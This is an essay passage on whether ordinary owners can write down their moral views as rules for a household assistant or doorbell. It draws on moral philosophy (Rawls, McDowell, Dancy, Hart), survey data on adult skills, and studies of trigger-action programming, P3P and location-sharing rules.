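This is worrying for someone writing a specification, because proofreading may not catch her mistakes. An owner who reads her rules back, or has the assistant recite them, is doing much what the people in the park did. If she typed "admit" where she meant "decline", she might miss the error and even explain to a friend why admitting the man is right. She has some advantages over them, since she composed the rules herself and can take her time, but she could also be reading them months after she wrote them.

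### What I would do, or what I want a machine to do for me?

Bendel proposed that a machine should behave as its owner would. Few owners would want this if it were taken literally. The woman with the headache is short with salespeople when she is tired, but she would rather her assistant were not. She would tell her mother a white lie herself, in a warm voice, and stop if her mother sounded suspicious, but she might find it chilling for a device to tell the same lie on standing orders. Anyone who writes a specification has to decide whether it describes their own conduct or sets a standard for something acting in their place.

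In experiments, people sometimes hold humans and machines to different standards. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which people expected machines to make more utilitarian choices than humans. For decisions about sharing scarce resources, however, more people thought an AI system should put fairness before total benefit than thought a human should.

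One experiment suggests that the programmer matters more than the machine. In it, 1,002 adults in the United States each read one of four versions of a trolley problem with four miners on a runaway train and one on the side rail. They then answered whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should divert the train |
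|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, in programming the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The differences between the repairman and the robot were not statistically significant. Approval fell when the description mentioned engineers, whether people were judging the robot or the engineers. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter rules because programmers have time to reflect, while a person at the lever has to decide under pressure.

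An owner writing rules is in the engineers' position, but when she answers the door herself she is more like the repairman. The difference between the engineers and the repairman is less clear than the main result. It was about eight percentage points on both questions, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050 for permissibility and 0.058 for what should happen). Since each participant saw only one version, the experiment also can't show that any individual holds two standards. A company's engineers are also answerable for their work in ways that a private owner may not be.

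Even so, the result is a reason to word the question carefully. The same woman, on the same evening, may sincerely give different answers to "Would you tell your mother you were out?" and "Should your assistant tell your mother you are out?" If a menu's designer asks the first question and the assistant treats her answer as an answer to the second, it may act in ways she disapproves of even if she knows her own moral preferences perfectly.

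### Making up one's mind by writing

Writing a specification can form its author's views as well as report them, though the argument so far has considered only views the author already holds. People drafting a will often discover as they write who ought to get the piano, and nobody thinks less of the will for that. Similarly, an owner who starts with no settled opinion about her brother may have one by the time she finishes, and a rule she has thought through may deserve more respect than her initial reactions.

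The philosopher John Rawls described such a process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about particular cases, leaving out those made hesitantly, in anger or fear, or with something to gain, and then looks for principles that would explain the rest. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and repeats this until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

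The woman with the headache might begin with the principle that her assistant must never mislead anyone. She thinks of her mother, who would worry all afternoon about a headache, and adds an exception for sparing people worry. Then she remembers that her brother might ring because he is worried about her, and after two years of silence she wants him to hear the truth. She can limit the exception to her mother, or ask why her mother should get a comfortable lie when her brother doesn't. She may conclude that she has been treating her mother like a child, and so drop both the exception and the judgment behind it, which she was sure of an hour earlier.

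The final interviews by Royzman's team showed this on a small scale. Faced with the conflict between their principle and their verdict on the siblings, one student changed the verdict and another gave up the principle. A third said he had only been reporting society's norm and did not share it. The fourth left the conflict unresolved. So some people can resolve such conflicts with a little help, although four students are too few to generalize from, and McHugh's complaint about social pressure applies here as well. Someone who revises a view because an interviewer seems to expect it becomes more consistent but has not necessarily thought any harder.

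The people in the park pose a more serious problem for this reply. They also formed views by explaining them, but those views were the ones the glue trick had left on the page. Hall and colleagues even suggest that the new attitudes might have lasted if nobody had told the participants about the trick. Giving reasons for a position makes it feel like one's own, even when someone else supplied it. An owner who reasons from a manufacturer's sample rules could end up sincerely defending the manufacturer's ethics. Rawls's method guards against this by constantly returning to cases, so the reply works only if owners test their rules against many cases rather than writing a list of principles in one sitting.

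Writing a specification of one's own morality takes time. The kidney study gives a rough idea of how much, though its participants only gave verdicts and did not have to write rules or resolve inconsistencies. At eight or nine seconds a choice, ten sessions of sixty choices come to about an hour and a half, and that was for one moral question with five details to weigh. Of the 82 people who signed up for the larger study, 29 answered every question. An owner has to deal with lies, promises, privacy and unwelcome relatives, and each time she changes a rule she has to recheck the cases it already settled. This would probably take several evenings, which is a lot of time to spend setting up a doorbell.

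She would also have to revisit it. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever fully reach reflective equilibrium, since there are always more arguments to consider. Liu and colleagues add the practical problem that people's values shift gradually and it is hard to tell when they have changed. The owner may act on outdated advice before she notices. If the woman makes up with her brother over a year of lunches, her rule about him will gradually become wrong, and the assistant will keep applying it until she remembers it exists.

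## Can a person's moral views be captured in written rules?

Suppose the woman with the headache has thought long enough that her judgments about her mother and brother no longer change from day to day, and she can give reasons for them. She still has to turn those judgments into rules, and some philosophers believe nobody can do this with a whole moral outlook, however well they understand it.

People who say that morality can't be written down may mean that no finite set of rules agrees with a thoughtful person's judgment in every case or, more modestly, that such a set exists but is too long or too subtle for anyone to write. Even if either claim is true, an incomplete set of rules could work well enough for a doorbell. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first claim, because they want to know what morality is like. An owner doesn't need to settle it, but their arguments are still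 useful to her as hints about where her file will go wrong.

### Knowing what to do without a rule

McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that a mature moral outlook cannot be codified in rules, taking kindness as his example. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity, rather like eyesight, to what situations require of us. It includes noticing when someone's feelings should not decide the matter, such as when an action will upset one person but another person's right to it matters more.

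A machine that runs on written rules needs its owner's ethics as a set of principles, so that each judgment follows from a principle and a fact. For example, if nobody should mislead my brother, and this reply would mislead him, then nobody should give it. McDowell denies that a moral outlook can supply such principles, even unspoken ones. However carefully someone wrote a moral code, he argues, she would find cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen even if she had not changed her mind since writing it, because her view always went beyond what she had written.

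McDowell's argument depends on that prediction, but he offers little evidence for it. He cites Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and otherwise relies on his readers to find codification "quite implausible". An optimist could reply that any unfinished code gets some cases wrong, and that adding a few more exceptions might complete it.

McDowell thinks such optimism rests on the prejudice that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle that someone could state. He answers it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8, up to 1,000. He then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before, and nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. We are confident that other pupils will write 1,002 because people share a sense of what counts as carrying on in the same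 way. McDowell thinks moral judgment can also rely on that shared sense, without a formula.

This removes one reason for believing that a complete moral code must exist, but it doesn't show that none exists. McDowell accepts that adding 2 has a formula, and a pocket calculator can apply it past 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that arguments of this kind seem to apply to any use of concepts or reasoning. If so, they don't show that morality is a special case.

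For anyone designing a rule language, McDowell's more important claim is that nobody can rank in advance the concerns that bear on a choice, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The friend's trouble stands out for her that evening, though on another evening something else might. In the rule language for ethicists and lawyers, by contrast, authors give every rule a priority when they write it.

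### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's case against moral principles, known as moral particularism, has two premises. The first, holism about reasons, is that a consideration that favours an action in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. The second is that a principle such as "lying is wrong" requires the same consideration to count the same way in every situation. If both premises are true, no principle of that kind is true.

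The evidence for holism consists largely of examples. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Levine reports two more of Dancy's examples in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*. Telling the truth is usually good, but willingly telling it to a Gestapo agent would be regrettable, even if he only wanted to know the time. Returning what you borrowed is also usually good, but not if you learn that the lender stole it.

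Dancy also argues from an analogy with belief. Hooker (1999) describes this argument in *Moral Particularism* in order to attack it. When something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same experience is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy holds that all reasons for belief depend on context in this way, and that reasons for action do too.

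Hooker doubts both steps. The full reason for believing that the thing is red may be that it looks red and that conditions are normal, and this fuller reason always counts in favor of the belief. Reasons for action also differ from reasons for belief when something outweighs them. If you rightly break a promise because of an emergency, you still owe an apology, whereas an outweighed reason for belief may have no remaining effect.

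Hooker's remedy is to state principles more carefully. Keeping a promise doesn't always count in an action's favour, since the promise may have been to do something wicked. But he thinks it always does if the promise is morally permissible and nobody used force or deceit to get it.

Other critics accept holism but deny that it leads to particularism. According to the Stanford entry, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the circumstances that determine whether something counts as a reason could themselves follow a finite pattern, which someone could write down. They think people who reliably judge new cases well must be relying on such a pattern. Their opponents reply that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances, so we don't need a complete set of principles to explain their success. Dancy answers that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents".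 That may be a problem for a philosopher looking for the foundations of ethics, but an owner's doorbell would work equally well whether the rules explained her judgments or merely matched them.

W. D. Ross's defence of principles, from 1930, helps her least. He listed general duties, which he called prima facie, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people. Each always counts, but another can outweigh it in a particular case, and Ross gave no formula for deciding which prevails. A doorbell using these duties could establish that misleading the owner's mother counts against a reply and that sparing her worry counts for it, but it could not work out what to say.

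A person can believe in moral principles without believing that a machine could apply them. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that many writers mistake particularism for the view that moral decisions should not be mechanical. Ross and Hooker would agree with that view, though neither is a particularist. Particularists and their opponents are therefore much closer than their dispute suggests on whether moral principles can be applied mechanically, which is the question that matters most for an owner's file.

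### Exceptions and unclear words

Most people don't mean their principles to hold without exception. Väyrynen observes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that we learn not to hurt others and also recognise that we may hurt an attacker in self-defence. A rule that applies unless something defeats it is called defeasible. The Stanford entry describes Mark Lance and Margaret Little's proposal to read "lying is wrong" in this way. On their reading, it holds under normal conditions, which do not include a murderer at the door asking where his victim is, or a game in which deception is part of the fun.

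A computer can apply a defeasible rule if the author lists what defeats it. "Never lie, except in games" would work if the computer could recognise a game. "Never lie under normal conditions" leaves the reader to work out the exceptions. Even a fixed list can leave the reader with decisions to make. Hooker suggests four exceptions to the duty not to harm people, for justified punishment, protecting the innocent, respecting people's informed wishes and "moral legitimate competition". Somebody must still decide which punishments are justified and which competition is legitimate.

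Ordinary words, like moral ones, can make a rule hard to apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture. He attributed it partly to our inability to foresee every combination of facts, and partly to our not having decided what we want in cases we didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles were thinking of traffic. When the electric car arrives, someone has to choose between quiet in the park and the child's pleasure, and the definition of "vehicle" can't settle that choice. Courts can interpret unclear laws, but a doorbell that follows written rules has to respond while the visitor waits, without a court to interpret them.

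### "Never lie on my behalf"

The woman with the headache might begin with this single rule, which works well at first. When a salesman asks for a minute of her time, the assistant truthfully tells him that she doesn't want to buy anything. The following cases are invented but plausible.

Suppose a woman has a rule that her assistant must not lie, and a former partner who has threatened her asks it whether she is at home. The assistant could refuse to answer without lying. But if it normally gives the neighbours a plain yes or no, he can infer from a refusal that she is in. She could have it refuse everybody, including her mother, but she chooses to add an exception that lets it lie to anyone who threatens a person in the house.

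Suppose a woman is writing down her rule against lying. Her mother telephones while she has a headache, so she adds an exception for lies that spare her mother worry. A month later an ambulance takes her to hospital, and her mother rings. The exception would let her lie about that too, which would horrify her, so she limits it to worry that serves no purpose.

A woman is planning a surprise party for her sister, who asks what she is doing on Saturday. A rule against lying could make an exception for surprises, but some people hate surprise parties, so the lie is acceptable only if her sister will enjoy the party. To apply the exception, the assistant has to predict whether she will.

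Her nephew asks whether she is in the kitchen while they are playing hide-and-seek, so she adds an exception for games. Then he cuts his hand and asks again. The exception must stop applying at once, even though nobody has announced that the game is over.

A friend who has left her husband is asleep in the owner's spare room, and the friend's mother calls to ask if she is there. The owner has promised to tell nobody. Refusing to answer might give the secret away, and the mother is no threat to anyone, so the owner ranks promises above honesty. But she has also promised her nephew not to say who broke the neighbour's window, and that ranking also allows the assistant to lie to the neighbour about it. She wants important promises, but not trivial ones, to outrank honesty.

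Her brother rings the bell, and the assistant tells him that she isn't available. This is true, but he leaves thinking she is out, although she especially wanted him to be told the truth. It is unclear whether she meant "lie" to include this. If she changes the word to "mislead", the rule forbids the reply to her brother, but it may also forbid many polite refusals that she likes.

She changes it anyway, and her rule now reads:

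```
Never mislead anyone on my behalf, unless
  - they threaten someone in the house, or
  - the truth would worry my mother to no purpose, or
  - it protects a surprise that they will enjoy, or
  - it is part of a game and nothing serious has happened, or
  - it keeps a promise that matters more than their need to know.
```

Anybody who can write a letter could have written this. Its exceptions also affect one another. If her sister rings on Saturday morning needing a lift to hospital, the line about surprises still permits a lie, because the owner attached the condition about serious events only to games. Five exceptions make ten pairs to check, and although software can find some contradictions, it can't determine which exception she would want to take priority.

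The first four exceptions depend mostly on facts that an assistant might learn, such as who has made threats and what her sister enjoys. But to decide whether a promise "matters more" than someone's need to know, as the last exception requires, the assistant must already have the moral judgment that the rule was supposed to give it. She could list her promises, but she will keep making new ones. Or she could replace all five exceptions with "unless I would want you to". That covers every case, including those she hasn't thought of, but it is no longer a specification, because nobody could check the assistant's compliance without asking her.

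Six cases can't prove that no finite list would work, and a patient owner might write a much better one. But each repair either left a gap or introduced a word that required judgment to apply, as McDowell would have predicted.

### How many cases are there?

If there were few enough cases, she could decide each one separately instead of writing general rules. Suppose that whether the assistant may mislead someone depends on ten yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether the caller is a relative, whether anyone is in danger and whether the owner has made a promise. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. At nine seconds each, roughly the pace of the people in the kidney study, she would finish in about two and a half hours. With twenty features there would be 1,048,576 cases, which would take her almost 330 eight-hour working days at the same pace.

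General rules make this manageable because each one depends on only a few of the features. "Never mislead my brother" depends only on who the caller is, so it covers every case in which he is the caller. If only one of the ten features concerns him, this four-word rule covers half the table. A menu can be short for the same reason. MOBO's user can reach any of its 512 profiles by making nine decisions.

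Rules that conflict also need an order of priority. Nine rules can be ordered in 362,880 ways (9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1), but they form only 36 pairs. An owner can set the whole order by saying which rule in each pair takes priority, as long as her answers are consistent. If she puts honesty above kindness, kindness above promises and promises above honesty, no order fits her answers.

A rule that ignores some features of a situation is simpler but less accurate, because it gives the wrong answer whenever one of those features should have changed the answer. For example, "Never mislead my brother" still applies when the surprise party is for him, and when a violent former partner has borrowed his phone.

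Ranking causes a different kind of error. In a strictly ranked morality, as Hooker describes it, the rules are never to do A, never to do B unless that is necessary to avoid A, and so on down the list. Suppose A is misleading someone and B is causing distress. The assistant will cause any amount of distress to avoid the smallest fib. If the owner reverses the order, it will tell an enormous lie to prevent a moment's disappointment. Most people would reject both results, because how much each consideration matters to them depends on the size of the lie and the severity of the distress. For an owner who thinks this way, all 362,880 possible orders may be wrong.

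### One man's attempt to calculate his conscience

Numbers, unlike ranks, let a large amount of something less important outweigh a small amount of something more important. A ceramic engineering researcher by training who posts as sweenesm has tried to express his own conscience in numbers. He aims to restrain advanced AI systems that could meet almost any situation, so his task is far bigger than a household owner's. But he offers the result as a template for people whose intuitions differ from his, and few owners would be better prepared, since he can program and has been interested in ethics for several years.

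He began with what he called an ethics calculator. In *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI*, he lists 55 kinds of change that make a decision better or worse, ranging from someone's death to errors of thought. His code includes all of them, some with placeholder formulas. He published it with the warning that "the program runs, just don't trust the outputs".

A later post, *Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI*, deals mainly with when a machine may violate someone's rights to protect others. This is his formula for how heavily killing a person should weigh on an ideal conscience:

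```
weight = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)
```

Here *h* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the person is already in harm's way, and *c* is their share of responsibility for being there. He uses *h* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.5 for someone well out of danger, which gives killing them a weight of about 91,000, compared with 1 for letting a typical person die. The machine chooses the option with the lowest total weight, so it would let about 90,000 people die rather than kill one such bystander to save them.

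People who endanger others count for less, according to eight levels of blame. At level 5, which includes highly distracted drivers, a person's weight falls to about 3. In his example, the machine would steer such a driver into a barrier to save four pedestrians from serious injury, but not to save one. He chose the weights for the higher levels by imagining how many innocent people he could let die before it felt right to kill the guilty one instead.

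Small changes to these values have large effects. He had earlier set *c* at 0.99 for deliberate attackers, which gives a weight of exactly 1 when *h* is 1. A bystander machine may kill an attacker to save one victim only if the weight is below 1, so it could not kill in this case. He has since raised *c* to 0.9999 for attackers who act on the spur of the moment, which lowers the weight to 0.01 and permits the killing. He reserves a weight of zero for people attempting suicide, but an owner who rounded 0.9999 to two decimal places would get 1.00 and give these attackers that weight too.

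He was still correcting formulas at the end of December 2024. By then he had equations for violating people's rights to life, bodily integrity and property, but none for the other items on his list of things that trouble a conscience, including lying. An assistant therefore could not yet have used his equations to decide what to say to the owner's mother.

A commenter raised the more basic objection that the calculator's code consisted of "suggestively-named variables with no pattern-matching to actually glue those variables to reality". A variable called *h* doesn't help a machine detect who is in danger. sweenesm replied that an advanced AI could connect the calculator to its own picture of the world. To do this, he said, it would need, among other things, models of all the known ways a human body can suffer pain, loss of function or death. Another reader doubted that the formulas would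 then be useful, since a machine able to apply them could instead follow an instruction to act on the values its owner would endorse after long reflection. sweenesm answered that a weaker machine might be able to do the calculations but not follow the instruction.

### Rules for a limited device

Rules that cover only part of their author's ethics may be enough for a doorbell, which makes no life-or-death decisions and can only answer, refuse to answer, take a message or call the owner. Even particularists leave room for such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require. No existing doorbell is morally sensitive, so it may need those crutches.

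A rule can also guide behaviour well without explaining why actions are right. The longer Stanford entry gives an example from the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains success but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. The owner's file only needs to give good advice. "Never tell anyone who is at home" would be a strange summary of her ethics, but it covers both the former partner and the friend in the spare room without requiring judgment about either. Amazon already designs its doorbell's replies in a similar way.

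Such a rule doesn't do everything she wanted. Her mother will worry, and her brother will get the same answer as the salesman. She may accept this if the alternative is to spend an evening writing exceptions. How much she can safely leave out depends on what the machine does when its rules don't fit the case. The robot vacuum cleaner's worst mistake is to kill a ladybird, but an assistant that won't reveal where she is while her nephew stands in the hall with a cut hand could do real harm. She would need at least one more rule for when to wake her.

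## How well do people without training write rules for others to follow?

The woman with the headache might write the missing rule as "Wake me for family and emergencies". A house-sitter would understand at once that either is a reason to wake her. If a programmer kept the "and" in the code, the assistant would wake her only for family emergencies, and not for a fire in the neighbour's kitchen.

Few experiments have asked ordinary people to write moral rules for a machine, but researchers have watched them write other kinds of rules, from database queries to instructions for their own medical care. Only some of these tasks closely resemble the owner's.

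### The people who would be writing

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its latest Survey of Adult Skills. One of the tests comes fairly close to what an owner would have to do. It measures adaptive problem solving, which includes defining a problem, finding a solution and adjusting it when the situation changes. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives these average results:

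| Level | Share of adults | Problems that people at this level can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 7.7% | Very simple, unchanging problems, usually with one step |
| 1 | 21.5% | Simple problems with one stated goal and few steps |
| 2 | 38.5% | Problems with several steps towards one target, where any changes are easy to see |
| 3 | 27.3% | Problems with several goals or constraints, whose parts affect one another |
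| 4 | 5.0% | Poorly defined problems that may change unexpectedly, with several criteria to weigh |

Telling a doorbell where couriers should leave parcels is a Level 1 problem at most. The honesty rule with its five exceptions looks more like Level 3, because the exceptions affect one another and the person writing the rule has several goals at once. About 32 per cent of adults reach Level 3 or higher. The comparison is rough, since the OECD didn't ask anyone to write rules, and people may reason better about their own families than about a test question.

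Scores also varied by country, with 11 per cent of adults in Japan at Level 1 or below and 56 per cent in Chile. People aged 55 to 65 scored lower on average than younger adults. The survey included nobody over 65, although many of the people who need a care robot will be over that age.

Choosing from a menu of ready-made rules requires less problem solving than writing them, but users still have to read the menu. In literacy, 26 per cent of adults scored at Level 1 or below, which means that at best they can find clearly marked information on a single page with few distractions. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18 per cent lack the most basic proficiency in all three of the survey's subjects, which are literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Many of these people probably couldn't follow a screen that explains the difference between lying and misleading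 in two careful paragraphs.

Very few adults write code. Eurostat's *Young people* (2024) reports that 7 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had written code in the previous three months, as had 13 per cent of those aged 16 to 29. The next generation is unlikely to change this soon. In 2025, 14.9 per cent of internet users aged 16 to 19 had recently written code (19.8 per cent of boys and 10.0 per cent of girls), according to Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026). Even the girls were more likely to have done so than the general population, so the figure for all adults must have been below 10 per cent.

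These surveys ask about recent activity, so they miss anyone who learned to program years ago and stopped. They also count someone who wrote three lines of code for homework. Eurostat measures general digital skills the same way, crediting people with a skill if they have recently done something that requires it. By this generous measure, Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024) found that 56 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills in 2023, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 65 to 74.

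A language that required its users to program would therefore exclude more than nine in ten owners. They could take lessons, so it matters more what untrained people can do with a little help and which mistakes they still make.

### "And", "or" and "not"

Almost any set of rules needs these three words, or something that does the same job. In a programming language each has one fixed meaning. "And" requires both conditions to hold, and "or" requires at least one. Here is the rule about waking the owner as she worded it, again in invented notation:

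```
if caller == "family" and situation == "emergency":
    wake_owner()
```

Someone who wants to hear about calls from family and calls about emergencies may write a rule that lets through "family and emergencies". The rule needs "or", because a call should get through if it belongs to either group. The phrase is correct English, since "and" here names two groups of calls. In "callers who are related to me and in trouble", the same word narrows one group down. English speakers switch between these uses without noticing.

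In *Tabular and Textual Methods for Selecting Objects from a Group*, Pane and Myers (2000) had untrained people write and interpret queries, which describe the objects to pick out of a group. People read "and" as "both" or as "either" depending on the context. They applied "not" to more or less of the query depending on whether the next connecting word was "and" or "or". They often ignored parentheses, which programmers use to group words.

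An owner's rule can go badly wrong in this way. Suppose the woman writes "Put through callers who are not salespeople or strangers". She wants to speak only to people she knows who aren't selling anything. Most programming languages would apply "not" to "salespeople" alone and put through anyone who either isn't selling something or is a stranger:

| Caller | What she meant | What the assistant does |
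|---|---|---|
| A friend | Put through | Puts through |
| A stranger with a question | Refuse | Puts through |
| A stranger selling windows | Refuse | Puts through |
| A cousin who sells windows | Refuse | Refuses |

This rule keeps away only her cousin. She could fix it by putting parentheses around "salespeople or strangers", but Pane and Myers give little reason to expect her to think of that.

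Researchers proposed a table whose layout shows which conditions belong together, so people don't have to choose between words like "and" and "or". Untrained people wrote queries more accurately in the table than in text, but they interpreted existing queries about equally well in both. A better layout might therefore help people write their rules without helping them check those rules a year later.

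*Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* (Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers, 2001) examined how people describe solutions to typical programming tasks in their own words, without being taught a notation. In one study, fourteen ten- and eleven-year-olds, nearly all without programming experience, described how a computer should run scenes from the game Pac-Man. About half of their statements described what should happen when an event occurred, such as Pac-Man meeting a ghost. The children also used "and" to mean "and next".

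This is encouraging for anyone designing a rule language, since an assistant at the door also needs to know what to do when something happens. People will have the same trouble with "and", "or" and "not" in moral rules, because it comes from combining conditions, whatever the conditions are about. Moral rules are harder in one respect, because an owner has to get the logic right and also say what counts as an emergency. Those participants only had to get the logic right, since everybody agrees on whether a shape is a blue square.

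Software has also improved since 2001. A program can now show an owner the four callers in the table and prompt her to pick the ones she wants to speak to, which would expose the mistake in seconds. But this method catches only mistakes that affect the cases the program selects.

### Rules for a smart home

The best evidence that ordinary people can write rules comes from home automation. In trigger-action programming, people write rules such as "if the doorbell rings, then pause the music" by picking a trigger and an action from lists. The website IFTTT ("if this, then that") made the format popular.

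Ur, McManus and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home*, had 226 people try writing rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Those without programming experience quickly learned to write rules with several triggers or actions. The researchers also analysed 67,169 rules that unpaid users had shared on IFTTT. Rules of this form could express most of what people in a separate online study said they wanted a smart home to do.

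For simple rules, then, people can meet the test of competence. But most of the triggers were easy for a device to detect, like the time or a movement in the hall. Ur and colleagues identified other triggers that would require machine learning, where software learns to recognise them from examples. An owner's moral rules would include many of these. "If a visitor is upset, be gentle" has the right form and takes a few seconds to write, but the device must work out who is upset. People who share their rules on a website are also keen volunteers, and the test of competence should not rely on them.

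Simple rules can also mean something different from what the people who wrote them expect. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes events, which happen at a moment, such as the door opening, from states, which last for some time, such as the door being open. It similarly distinguishes actions that are over at once, such as sending a message, from those that leave something changed, such as switching on a light. In two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made mistakes when they wrote rules to produce a given behaviour.

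Many people who write the rule "If I have a headache, silence the doorbell" would expect the bell to work again once the headache has gone. But if the device applies the rule only at the moment the headache begins, the bell stays silent until someone turns it back on. The owner would need another rule for the end of the headache, and she has no reason to write one if she thinks the first rule covers it. She might not discover the problem until a friend asks why she hasn't been answering the door.

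The order of the parts can matter too. "When my brother arrives while I am asleep, take a message" applies when he comes to visit. "When I fall asleep while my brother is here, take a message" would oddly have the assistant take a message in the middle of his visit. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues included both mistakes, the missing second rule and the swapped parts, among ten kinds of error in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019). They showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained an error, and asked what would happen. For most kinds of error, people had more trouble predicting the outcome correctly when the rule contained one. This is a problem for an owner, because the faulty rules are the ones she most needs to understand.

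Confusing events and states may cause more trouble in moral rules than in rules for lighting. A promise takes a moment to make and can bind someone for years. Insults, apologies and favours also happen at a particular time and change how people should treat each other afterwards. If the woman writes "When my brother apologises, treat him as family", she has to decide whether she means only that evening or from then on, and whether another quarrel would cancel it. Writing smart-home rules gives her no practice at this, because they don't involve forgiving anyone.

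In 2014, owners built their rules by choosing from lists. Now they can dictate an instruction to an assistant such as Alexa+, and software can turn a sentence into a rule, so choosing the right trigger from a menu is no longer much of an obstacle. A good assistant might also ask when the doorbell should start ringing again. The owner can answer that easily but may find the same question about her brother much harder.

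### A language for privacy preferences

The proposal for a shared moral file had a predecessor on the web, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, made P3P an official recommendation in 2002. A website would use an agreed XML vocabulary to describe what it did with personal data. The user's browser would compare this description with the user's preferences and accept the site, block it or warn the user. P3P therefore had a controlled vocabulary, which Giller left to future work for his morality language.

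A companion language called APPEL was for writing down the preferences. This rule, slightly shortened, blocks sites that use personal data to market things to visitors, whether by telephone or otherwise:

```
<appel:RULE behavior="block">
  <p3p:POLICY>
    <p3p:STATEMENT>
      <p3p:PURPOSE appel:connective="or">
        <p3p:contact/>
        <p3p:telemarketing/>
      </p3p:PURPOSE>
    </p3p:STATEMENT>
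  </p3p:POLICY>
</appel:RULE>
```

The attribute "connective" has six possible values. If the author leaves it out, the language assumes "and", and the browser blocks only sites that list both purposes. An author who means "or" can therefore make the familiar mistake of writing "and" just by forgetting the attribute.

APPEL's designers did not expect everyone to write such files. In their 2002 draft, they acknowledged that users might find it difficult to specify sophisticated preferences even with a well-made interface, and suggested that people could install a set of rules from an organisation they trusted. In *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P* (2003), Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues showed that APPEL's users could directly state only what they found unacceptable, that simple preferences were hard to express and that mistakes were easy to make. They were promoting a replacement,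 but these flaws were in the language itself and would have affected experts too.

Lorrie Cranor, who had worked on both languages, led the design of Privacy Bird so that users didn't have to write APPEL. The tool showed a bird in the browser that was green when a site's policy matched the user's preferences and red when it conflicted with them. Users chose a low, medium or high setting, or ticked boxes to make their own. Cranor, Guduru and Arjula explain in *User Interfaces for Privacy Agents* (2006) why even this was hard to design. Privacy preferences were often complex, and people had little experience of putting them into words. Many also didn't know the experts' terms or understand how their own behaviour affected their privacy.

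Cranor's team also had to decide how much to leave out. P3P distinguished 12 purposes for collecting data, 6 kinds of recipient and 17 categories of data, which makes 1,224 combinations even without counting how long the site keeps the data. At nine seconds for each combination, a user would need about three hours to say which were acceptable. Users could choose one of three broad settings in a moment, but someone else had decided what settings such as "medium" meant.

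P3P failed more because of websites than because of users. The major browser to use it, Microsoft's Internet Explorer, applied it mainly to cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise their visitors. By default, it blocked some cookies from sites that supplied no short policy, so sites had a reason to supply one whether or not it was true. In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues examined the short policies of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy from advice on how to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Google's policy was a sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted it. The consortium declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

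Very few people had any reason to write privacy preferences, so this history can't show that they are unable to. It is still relevant to a moral markup language, because an owner's file is worth her effort only if manufacturers make their machines follow it honestly. P3P didn't achieve this, even with a published standard, a detailed vocabulary and a place in the world's leading browser. Moral rules would also need a larger vocabulary, including ideas less clear than "telemarketing", such as "a promise that matters more than their need to know".

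### Testing people's rules against their own choices

In *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Policies in a Mobile Social Networking Application*, Sadeh, Hong and colleagues (2009) studied rules about who may know where you are, which are very similar to rules about what a doorbell may tell visitors. Their application, PeopleFinder, let people share their location with friends, relatives and colleagues. For example, a user could let her colleagues see her location during office hours and her sister see it at any time.

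In a laboratory study, 19 participants wrote rules for when to reveal their location. They then decided whether they would want to reveal it in response to individual requests, which the researchers had tailored to each participant's acquaintances and routine. The rules matched the participants' decisions 59 per cent of the time. After the participants revised their rules, this rose only to 65 per cent.

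This is almost exactly the test of fidelity, and the result is poor. The participants' revised rules still went against their wishes on about one request in three, where random guessing between the two possible answers would be wrong half the time. This happened even though they had no markup to type or formal logic to learn, and were writing about their own lives and people they knew.

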